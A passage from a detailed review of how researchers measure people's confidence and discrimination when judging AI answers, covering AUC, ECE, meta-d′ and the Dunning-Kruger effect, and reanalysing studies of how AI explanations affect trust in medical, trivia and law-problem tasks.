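|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overconfidence | 0 points | 15 points | 0 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.2225 | 0.170 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

A study that reported only AUC would miss the harm done by the persuasive explanations, and one that reported only ECE would miss that the informative ones help her decide what to check. If she checks the ten answers she is least sure of, she will find four of the six errors in each of Cases A and B, and five in Case C. Discrimination is just as valuable in the confidence an AI displays to its users. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an AI's accuracy stayed at 66%, but people decided more accurately when its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

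Ties need half credit because people often repeat round numbers. Steyvers and colleagues print a formula that gives ties no credit. As printed, it gives 0.38 in Case A, which is below the chance level of 0.5, and 0 for someone who says 70% every time. They also name the Mann-Whitney statistic, which normally gives half credit, so their published values may well be right, but anyone who implements the printed formula will get wrong values.

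AUC is undefined for a person who gets everything right or everything wrong, because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. On the six-question test in *Designing Against Deskilling*, this excluded 64 of the 146 people who had practised without AI and 63 of the 137 who had plain AI help. The average AUCs therefore describe only a little over half of each group.

Older studies often report a correlation between confidence and correctness, such as phi or gamma. Fleming and Lau advise against these measures because they can change when people become more confident overall, even if people get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

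### Meta-d′ and the difficulty of the task

A less obvious weakness of AUC is that it tends to rise as the task gets easier. Someone who is purely guessing on a yes/no task has no way to tell her correct answers from her errors. As she improves, she has more evidence both for choosing an answer and for judging it. A person who uses all her evidence perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.66 if she is right 69% of the time, and about 0.80 if she is right 84% of the time. An explanation that improves people's answers can therefore raise AUC without making them better at judging those answers.

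Meta-d′ is a measure that corrects for this. It comes from signal detection theory, which models how people tell two kinds of things apart. Suppose a person has to spot synthetic faces. Each face gives her an impression somewhere on a line from clearly real to clearly synthetic. Her impressions of real faces form one bell curve, and her impressions of synthetic faces form another. Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

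d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of synthetic faces that a participant calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real faces that she calls synthetic. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If the rates are 69% and 31%, their z values are about 0.5 and −0.5, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that a participant would need to produce her confidence ratings if she used all of her evidence when rating. A program calculates how often an ideal rater with each possible d′ would give each rating to right and wrong answers, then picks the d′ that best fits the participant's ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by her actual d′ gives the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′). Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 1 as ideal, and a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the rating.

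Suppose the 20 questions in the example were yes/no questions, and the person had answered them herself without leaning towards either answer. Her d′ would be 1.05 in all three cases. Meta-d′ would be about 1.0 in Cases A and B, so the ratio would be about 0.95. An AUC of 0.62 is close to the best anyone could do at this accuracy with only two confidence levels, even though it looks poor. In Case C, meta-d′ would be about 2.1 and the ratio about 2, which she could not achieve with only the evidence behind her answers.

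AUC and the ratio can even rank the same results in opposite orders. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), language models classified sentences and rated their confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUC when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. DeepSeek's task was easier for it, which raised its AUC.

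Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data from people doing visual tasks. AUC and meta-d′ both rose steeply as the tasks got easier, while the ratio fell slightly. Subtracting d′ instead of dividing by it overcorrected more, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* also advises against subtraction. Rahnev still recommends the ratio as a default, but under conditions that few studies of AI explanations meet:

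- The task has two options.
- Each person makes at least 100 decisions. When Rahnev compared scores from odd and even trials, the average correlation was 0.86 with 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50.
- The items are similarly difficult, because mixing easy and hard ones inflates the ratio.
- People are right more than about 69% of the time, since dividing by a d′ near zero gives wild results.

The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had only 28 decisions per person. Programs such as *HMeta-d* help when each person makes few decisions, because they estimate the ratio for a whole group at once. This improves the estimate of the group's average, but 28 decisions are still too few to rank individuals.

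### When the answer came from an AI

The ratio is based on the assumption that a person uses the same evidence to decide and to judge her confidence, which fails if she takes the answer from an AI. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a subject copies an AI that is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions. Her answers have a d′ of about 2.6, but that is the AI's sensitivity. She can't tell which answers are wrong, so her meta-d′ is near 0, and so is the ratio. She had no evidence of her own, yet she scores the same as someone who had good evidence and ignored nearly all of it when judging her confidence. An explanation that persuaded more people to copy a good AI would lower the ratio for the same reason.

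The ratio can also rise above 1 when someone settles on an answer and then reads an explanation that reveals a mistake, because their confidence then draws on evidence that their decision did not. This could explain Case C, but so could a set of questions that were half easy and half hard, which would produce the same ratio. Rahnev therefore warns against assuming that a ratio above 1 means that people gained information after deciding.

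A further problem is deciding what counts as a hit. Pearson and colleagues gave people advice on whether each face was real. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from other humans, and was right half the time. They counted a correct classification after correct advice as a hit, and an incorrect classification after incorrect advice as a false alarm. In both cases, people followed the advice, so the reported d′ of 0.90 measures how well they told good advice from bad. Pearson and colleagues interpret the negative response bias (−0.28) as a tendency to call faces real, but under their coding it is a tendency to follow the advice. On average, people followed 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of advice and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. Those averages alone give a d′ of 0.87 and a bias of −0.26, close to the reported values.

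Pearson and colleagues also report a meta-d′ of 0.13 for the group with AI advice, and conclude that people understood their own abilities well. Since that group's d′ was 0.87, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would be about 0.15, which suggests very little insight. This ratio is meaningful only if both figures used the same definition of a hit.

For questions with four options, some researchers relabel every response as "correct" or "incorrect" and calculate meta-d′ from those labels. Servajean and Servajean caution that this can violate the measure's assumptions, and note that some researchers avoid it for this reason.

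For most studies of explanations, it is better to ask people how likely the AI's answer is to be right and calculate AUC from their replies. If both groups see the same AI answers, the same answers are correct in both, whatever people finally decide. A higher AUC then means that people got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and it needs no correction for accuracy. The ratio is still useful for a stage in which people answer alone, if the study is long enough.

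### Pooled answers

Pooling everyone's answers can hide individual miscalibration. If two people answer the same number of questions with 80% confidence every time, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 100%, each is miscalibrated by 20 points, but their pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

Pooling can also make a group's answers show discrimination that no individual has. Suppose one person says 90% on each of ten questions and gets nine right, while another says 60% on each of ten and gets six right. Each has an AUC of 0.5, because their confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The pooled AUC is 0.70, because the more confident person is also more accurate. Pooling can also hide discrimination if people use different parts of the scale. If one person gives 70% to right answers and 60% to wrong ones, and another gives 90% and 80%, both have a perfect AUC of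 1. But if each has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their pooled AUC is 0.75. Steyvers and colleagues therefore calculated AUC for each person, although they had too little data to do the same for ECE.

Individual scores have the opposite problem, because luck can look like a difference between people. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), a later version of their study of law problems, reports an average AUC of 0.62. For 36 of the 246 participants, the AUC was no better than chance, and the paper describes their confidence as effectively random or worse. But a typical participant had only 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones. If everyone's true AUC were 0.62, luck would put about 40 people, roughly one in six, below 0.5. The 36 may therefore be no worse than the rest at judging their answers.

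### Low scorers and the ends of the scale

Researchers often sort people by score and find that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most. This pattern, the Dunning-Kruger effect, can arise without any difference in self-knowledge. Suppose everyone has a 65% chance of solving each of 20 problems and correctly expects to solve 13. By chance alone, the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 10.3 and appear to overestimate by 2.7, while the highest-scoring quarter will average about 15.7 and appear to underestimate by the same amount. This is regression to the mean, because sorting by score puts the unlucky people in one group and the lucky people in another.

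Fernandes and colleagues found such a gap. The 110 people in the lowest group solved 10.8 problems on average and estimated 15.3, while the 22 in the highest group solved 16 and estimated 17.7. Everyone's tendency to overestimate explains why both groups guessed too high, but luck could explain at least part of the difference between them. They warn that such plots can mislead. Sorting people by their scores on half of the problems and measuring overestimation on the other half guards against this, because bad luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second.

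Fleming and Lau point out that a single estimate of one's score also can't separate a general tendency to be confident from an inability to recognise one's errors. *Skill and self-knowledge* disputes the usual account of the Dunning-Kruger effect on these grounds. Unskilled people may well be less able to tell which of their answers are wrong, but that isn't necessarily why they overestimate their scores.

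The ends of the scale cause a similar distortion. Someone who solved 19 of 20 problems can overestimate their score by only one but underestimate it by up to 19. Someone who solved two can overestimate by up to 18 but underestimate by only two. Careless or random guesses therefore look like overconfidence among low scorers and underconfidence among high scorers. Fernandes and colleagues handled the upper limit with a statistical model that treats an estimate of 20 as "20 or more".

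Probability scales have the same problem. On a scale from 50% to 100%, people who are guessing can err only by being too confident. If half of them say 50% and half say 60%, they are 5 points overconfident on average. Someone who is already 95% sure can become only 5 points surer. An explanation may therefore seem to affect confidence less on easy questions only because people's confidence was already near the top of the scale.

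### What to report

A study should give these figures for the answer-only group and for each group with an explanation:

- the number of people, the number of decisions each person made, and the exact confidence question
- the share of the AI's answers that were correct, the share of people's final answers that were correct, and how often the two matched
- average confidence, overall and separately for correct and incorrect answers
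- mean overconfidence
- a calibration curve with the number of answers behind each point
- the Brier score and its three parts
- the average of people's individual AUCs, with half credit for ties and the number of people left out
- the difference between the groups on each measure, with a 95% confidence interval that treats people, not single answers, as the independent units

Expected calibration error (ECE) is optional if the study reports the other measures. Researchers who include it should state the number and type of bins and use the same number of answers from each group. If they also publish each individual answer with the person's confidence and the AI's answer, others can recalculate all the results with different bins or a different treatment of ties.

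## What explanations do to confidence in the AI's answer

An explanation can make people more confident in all of an AI's answers, or more confident in its right answers and less confident in its wrong ones. Experiments have found both effects, sometimes in the same group of people.

### People's confidence and the model's own

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to state the probability that a language model's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers using only the question, the model's text and their own knowledge. One group of 122 people read the model's ordinary explanations, and the other 179 read versions that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

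The researchers compared people's probabilities with the model's. On multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, relative to the other three letters. On trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

The calibration gap is the difference between people's expected calibration error (ECE) and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between people's AUC and the model's.

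| Model and questions | AUC of the model's probabilities | Average AUC of people's probabilities | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

People who read the ordinary explanations were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ECE was much higher than the model's in all three cases, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mostly due to overconfidence.

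These gaps don't show that the explanations caused the overconfidence. Everyone in this part of the study saw an explanation, so people may have trusted language models just as much before reading one. The choice of questions may also have added to the overconfidence, because the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The researchers picked questions to cover the range of the model's confidence fairly evenly, which probably also raised the models' AUCs, because more varied probabilities can better separate right answers from wrong ones.

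The results also come from old models and from participants who mostly lacked specialist knowledge. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the same level of trust would be closer to their actual accuracy. People would not necessarily be better at spotting the mistakes that remain, though a physicist would have a better chance with the question about the carts than most of these participants did.

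### Longer explanations

The experiment with the 179 people who read altered explanations provides better evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers varied the text while keeping the AI's answer the same. They prompted the model to say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation or a short one. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons and was about nine words long, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

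Steyvers and colleagues found that people rated answers with a short explanation as more likely to be correct than answers with none, and answers with a long explanation as more likely still. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was over 100 for short explanations against none and 25 for long against short.

Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference than if it did. Both AUCs were below the 0.59 to 0.60 that people reached with ordinary explanations. This is probably because the model had to sound sure or unsure regardless of whether it was right, so people adjusted their confidence to wording that didn't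 indicate whether the answer was correct.

A long explanation usually contains both more words and more reasons than a short one, so the experiment can't show which of the two raised people's confidence.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The opening words of an answer strongly affected people's confidence in it. They gave the lowest probabilities of being correct to answers that began with "I am not sure" and the highest to those that began with "I am sure". If a system used these phrases only when the model's own probabilities justified them, people's confidence should become more accurate.

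Steyvers and colleagues used responses they had already collected to simulate a system that matches the certainty of its wording to the model's probability. No participant used such a system. The researchers set two cut-offs on the model's probability and kept only the responses to "not sure" for questions below the lower cut-off, to "somewhat sure" for those in between, and to "sure" for those above the higher one. In the remaining data, about a third of the total, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were smaller than with ordinary explanations.

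A real system might do better or worse than the simulation. People who noticed that "not sure" usually came before a mistake might rely on the phrase more, while others might stop noticing it. Prompting a model to sound unsure can also produce bad reasons. The right answer to the question about the carts was "velocity", but the reason given in the unsure version was that the carts might be moving in different directions, even though they had stuck together.

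In the simulation, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Participants who learned that an answer was doubtful still had to find a better one, and they rarely could. More accurate confidence would have helped if they could have looked up the doubtful answers or asked an expert.

### Accepting more answers or telling them apart

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation with showing the answer alone. They recruited high school graduates, about 25 per group, to judge answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had given to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

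One group saw a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, and another saw a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. The remaining groups saw the model's full reasoning trace or a summary of it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 6 points |
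| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 16 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 15 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 21 points |

Another table in the paper implies slightly different rates, such as 61% and 53% for the answer-only group, but the pattern is the same.

The share of all answers accepted measures people's willingness to believe the AI, and the difference in acceptance rates between right and wrong answers measures discrimination. One-sided explanations increased both. Acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones, whereas greater willingness alone should have raised the two rates by similar amounts. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. With two-sided explanations, people accepted as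 many answers as the answer-only group did, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces judged 60.5% of the answers correctly, and people who saw two-sided explanations judged 60.4% correctly. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

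False trust, the share of wrong answers among those that people accepted, was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the others. These figures suggest that the explanations, if anything, reduced false trust, although the paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. The researchers attribute the answer-only group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they had assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

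Two-sided explanations are still better than traces when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with traces accepted about seven more of the right answers and about seven more of the wrong ones than people with two-sided explanations did, so traces are better when rejecting a right answer does more harm.

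The arguments against an answer had an effect even when they were weak. For a calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly, they listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, that the AI had not made. Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of right answers by 6 points and of wrong ones by 11 compared with one-sided explanations, so they may have worked partly by making people more cautious in general.

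The groups were too small to settle most of these comparisons. Palod and colleagues compared every other group with the two-sided one, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions. With two-sided explanations, judgments were significantly more accurate than with the answer only (p = 0.032), and people accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). Traces and two-sided explanations didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how often people accepted right or wrong answers.

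Even the significant results are uncertain. A simple comparison of percentages gives a 7.3-point gain in accuracy from two-sided explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The more complex model gave a more precise result than this comparison, which is a reason for caution because allowing for repeated answers from the same person normally makes a result less precise.

The claim that traces, summaries and one-sided explanations mislead people depends on comparing them with the answer-only group, but none of these tests makes that comparison. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent suggests that traces raised acceptance of right answers by 2 to 28 points. Their effect on acceptance of wrong answers could have been anywhere from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise.

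After each judgment, people said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations and 57% of traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they didn't. The paper's percentages imply that the AI was right in 55% of the cases where people found the trace helpful and 44% of the others, so acceptance varied far more than accuracy did. People may have treated a trace's helpfulness as a stronger sign of accuracy than it was, or they may have called a trace unhelpful because they had just rejected its answer.

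### When it pays to believe the AI more

If an AI is usually right, people can benefit from following it more closely even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, with 257 medical students who each diagnosed 15 cases. An earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, describes the experiment in detail. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right in about 73% of cases. Some students also saw the reasons for the advice, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count. The researchers paid the students under a quadratic rule, which rewards honest probabilities.

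When the AI was right, students who saw explanations gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 93.7%, compared with 87.4% for students who didn't. When the AI was wrong, the averages were 9.4% with explanations and 14.3% without. Khanna and colleagues call this probability "accuracy", so they report that explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The draft's abstract gives 4.3 and 4.6 points instead, but its results table agrees with the newer version.

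Because the AI was right in most cases, the explanations raised the average probability of the correct diagnosis by 3.3 points. If the gain when the AI is right and the loss when it is wrong did not change with the AI's accuracy, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time.

The explanations mainly hurt students whose first diagnosis was correct. When the AI then recommended a different diagnosis, the final probability these students gave the correct one averaged 36% without an explanation and 21% with one. When the student was wrong and the AI was right, explanations raised this average from 75% to 88%.

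Explanations also made students more confident in their final diagnoses, whether the AI was right or wrong. To measure confidence, the researchers squared the probability a student gave to each diagnosis and added up the squares. The score is 0.2 for someone who gives all five diagnoses the same probability, and 1 for someone who is certain. Explanations raised the score from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right, and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. Someone who puts 94% on one diagnosis and divides the rest evenly scores about 0.886, so students were very confident even when the AI was wrong.

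The draft treats this as false confidence, but its figures allow a fairer test. The sum of squares is also the average probability that a student should expect to have given to the correct diagnosis. Suppose she gives appendicitis 80% and gastritis 20%. If her probabilities are sound, there is an 80% chance that she gave the correct diagnosis 80%, and a 20% chance that she gave it 20%. On average that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Her overconfidence is the difference between this expectation and the probability she really gave to the correct diagnosis. The averages for all cases, with the AI's right and wrong advice combined, are:

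| Advice | Expected probability of the correct diagnosis | Actual probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 87.7% | 67.9% | 20 points |
| With explanation | 91.2% | 71.2% | 20 points |

The students were badly overconfident, equally so with and without the explanations. The explanations raised the students' confidence by about as much as they improved the accuracy of their beliefs.

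Khanna and colleagues estimated confidence in the AI by calculating how accurate it would have to be to justify how far students moved towards its diagnosis. Averaged over all cases, students acted as if the AI was right about 82% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them. Its actual accuracy was 73% in both groups, so by this measure the explanations increased existing overconfidence by about 4 points. Students' own beliefs could still improve because they followed an AI that was usually right, but the explanations did not make its answers more accurate.

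Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a smaller randomized experiment with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over no explanation. Students who saw misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. The researchers call this a failure of calibration, but in this report's terms it is a failure of discrimination.

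More experienced readers may be harder to mislead. In a study of AI help with diagnosing skin conditions (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model's explanations made lay users more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but experienced primary care physicians benefited either way. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

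### Explanations that readers can check

Physicians can compare an explanation with what they know, but other readers need something in it that they can check, such as a contradiction, a link or a reference to the question.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Theta was right half the time. Its replies included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

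When Theta was right and gave no sources, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time with an explanation and 67.2% without one. Explanations also increased agreement with its wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced agreement with wrong ones. The researchers had seen an example of this in an earlier study of 16 people who used ChatGPT. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the first square gets one grain and the number doubles on each later square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size and gave a wrong answer, which the participant accepted at first but corrected after checking the sources.

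The main experiment used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each question had two options, so when Theta was wrong, it gave the answer most people would have guessed on their own. Participants may therefore have chosen some of the same wrong answers without Theta's influence, although this was equally true with and without explanations.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

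But contradictions are rare, and their absence is only weak evidence that an answer is right. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, and only 3 of the 12 for wrong answers did. A reader who caught all three would be left with 12 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and should be only 57% confident in each, compared with 50% before she read anything. Kim and colleagues also identified the contradictions afterwards and did not vary them on purpose. With only three cases, something else about those questions could have made people doubt the answers.

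People in this experiment rated their confidence in their own final answer on a seven-point scale, and their ratings were higher when the reply included an explanation, sources or both. The high ratings include those of people who were sure Theta was wrong after checking a source, so the higher confidence with sources may have been justified.

An explanation can also cite evidence the reader already has. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores before giving its final answer. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often.

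One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system reasoned correctly but miscounted, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and a clear explanation. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept its answer. Anyone who can list the elements can check that reasoning, which they couldn't do with a confidence score alone. Teams that chose between conflicting answers by their confidence scores were right only about half the time.

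The result about clues is a correlation. The systems wrote their own explanations, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better at answering, or may have cited clues mainly on easier questions. A controlled test would give some teams an explanation with the clues and others the same explanation without them.

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations a team chose. Quotation marks predicted a team's choice 70% of the time but were a weak sign of a right answer. GPT-4o's ratings of how well an explanation reflected what the question asked predicted correctness 76% of the time, compared with about 59% for assuming the AI was always right. Yet these ratings did little to predict which explanation a team chose. Citing evidence from the question was among the best predictors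 of both correctness and team choice.

This suggests that players overlooked useful signs of quality. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have known many of the answers and given higher ratings to explanations that reached them. In that case, its ratings reflect knowledge that the players didn't have, and reading more carefully would not have helped them.

### Why acceptance can't stand in for confidence

Only some of these experiments can show whether explanations made people overconfident.

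| Study | What people reported | Can it show overconfidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Probability that the AI's answer is right | Yes |
| Khanna and colleagues | Probability of each possible diagnosis | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Their own answer, and confidence in it from 1 to 7 | No, only changes in confidence |
| Palod and colleagues | Whether the AI's answer is right, and confidence in that judgment from 1 to 7 | No, and the paper gives no confidence results by group |
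| Gor and colleagues | The team's answer before and after AI help | No, only changes of answer |

Acceptance of the AI's answer is a poor substitute for a measure of confidence in it, because acceptance changes only when confidence crosses a threshold. Suppose people accept an answer whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. An explanation that raises a person's confidence from 45% to 55% turns a rejection into an acceptance. One that raises it from 55% to 95% does not affect acceptance, so a study that measured only acceptance would miss the change, even though it is four times as large.

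Palod and colleagues could therefore have missed a large effect. Acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54% when people saw traces, but those who accepted wrong answers after seeing traces may have been much more confident than those who saw only the answer. The participants' seven-point ratings could show whether this happened.

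## What AI help does to people's confidence in their own answers

People who work with an AI can overrate their own answers even if they know that the AI makes mistakes, so studying their trust in the AI isn't enough to determine how well they judge those answers.

### The claim that AI use makes people overestimate themselves

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports on a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved law school admission problems with ChatGPT. The title is a causal claim, which is true only if people who use AI overestimate their scores by more than they would have without it.

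Study 1 gives good evidence that people overestimate their scores when they use AI. Its 246 participants, who all used ChatGPT, overestimated by about 3.5 of 20 problems. To test whether people overestimate more with AI than without it, the researchers compared these participants with people who had solved the same problems without AI for a study published in 2021. They fitted one statistical model to both samples, and the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with AI (0.45 against 0.23 on the model's scale). Converted back into scores, the model's figures imply that the earlier sample overestimated by just over one problem.

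Comparing results with an old sample is risky because it may differ from the new one in pay, recruitment and much else besides the AI, so Study 2 included its own group without AI. The researchers recruited 500 people, half to work with ChatGPT and half without it, and promised extra money to those who estimated their own scores accurately. They analysed data from 245 people with AI and 207 without.

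| Study 2 | With ChatGPT | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 | +3.60 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 | +3.51 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 | −0.09 |
| Average AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 | +0.01 |

People overestimated their scores by almost four problems whether or not they had AI. A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference, from 0.9 problems less overestimation with AI to 0.7 more. This interval is consistent with a modest effect in either direction, but not with AI doubling the overestimation.

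Fernandes and colleagues note that overestimation was slightly larger without AI in Study 2. Their model's estimates were 0.63 for people with AI and 0.75 for people without, which reverses the order in Study 1, but they describe the doubled bias of Study 1 as "less pronounced" in Study 2. Aalto University mentions that half the participants worked without AI but doesn't give their results.

Koch says the gap between people's scores and their self-assessments widens with AI, and illustrates this with a gain of about 3 points and an overestimate of about 4. The gain compares the scores of people with and without AI, while the overestimate compares people's guesses with their own scores. The gap widens only if people overestimate their scores by more with AI than without it, and they did not do so in Study 2.

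The figures above are from the preprint. The study has since appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Koch cites the journal version and gives the same sample sizes and the same approximate gain and overestimate.

Uneven exclusions also weaken Study 2. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, nearly all for finishing too quickly. People who rush may score badly, estimate their scores carelessly or both, so excluding them could have raised or lowered the no-AI group's overestimate. It is also unclear why this group overestimated so much more than the 2021 sample. The promised bonus may have contributed, since an earlier experiment found slightly higher confidence when people had a financial reason to judge themselves accurately.

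### What did change with AI

People with AI solved more problems and were more confident in their answers. In Study 2, their confidence on a 0-to-100 slider averaged 86.0 for right answers and 82.6 for wrong ones, compared with 77.6 and 73.0 without AI. Weighting these figures by how often people were right gives an overall average of about 85 with AI and 75 without.

Confidence rose by about 10 slider points with AI, while accuracy rose by 18 percentage points, from 49% to 67%. If slider positions were percentages, people would have been about 27 points overconfident without AI and 18 points overconfident with it. The slider wasn't labeled in percentages, so neither figure is reliable. The fall in overconfidence is a more reliable finding, because AI could only have made people more overconfident about single answers if 10 points on the slider stood for more than 18 percentage points.

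People with AI help made fewer mistakes (about 6.7 instead of 10.3), but they were more confident in each mistake, and their confidence was no better a guide to which answers needed checking.

The other change concerns the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of low scorers to overestimate themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that AI removed it. In their model, a person's estimate depends on

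(skill + bias) ÷ noise

where bias is the general tendency to overestimate. If noise equals 1, everyone's estimate is too high by the same amount on the model's scale. If it is above 1, estimates move towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate more and strong performers less. In Study 2 the noise was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. The interval for the second figure, 0.93 to 1.36, includes 1, so the researchers count the effect as gone.

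On the ordinary scale of 20 problems, it shrank but didn't disappear. The model's central estimates imply these overestimates:

| A person who can be expected to solve | Overestimate without AI | Overestimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 problems | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 14 of 20 problems | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The direct comparison agrees. Even with AI, the lowest-scoring group in Study 2 overestimated significantly more than the highest-scoring group.

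There were also fewer distinctly weak performers with AI. Scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 without AI and 2.4 with it, and luck alone would produce about 2.1 if everyone had the same chance of solving each problem. Many of the low scorers with AI were probably unlucky, so regression to the mean is a factor. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they did, rather than improving anyone's self-knowledge.

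Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that people usually asked ChatGPT once and trusted the result, and suggested that this left them with few cues for judging their own work. In Study 1, 145 of the 246 participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by copying and pasting, and they overestimated their scores by an average of 3.8 problems. The 53 who said they used it only to check their own answers overestimated by about 3.0. (The paper's table gives this group a different average, but two rows seem to be swapped, because the score printed for a group of 17 could come from 53 people but not from 17.) Participants chose how to use ChatGPT, so copying may not explain the difference. People in Study 2 who had to reason through every problem alone overestimated just as much, so copying from an AI can't be the main reason people misjudge their scores on this test.

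### People who rate their AI knowledge highly

"Higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence," Welsch told Aalto University. After working on the problems, participants completed a 31-item questionnaire about how well they could understand, critically assess and apply AI. Those who rated their technical understanding higher tended to overestimate their scores on the problems more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2.

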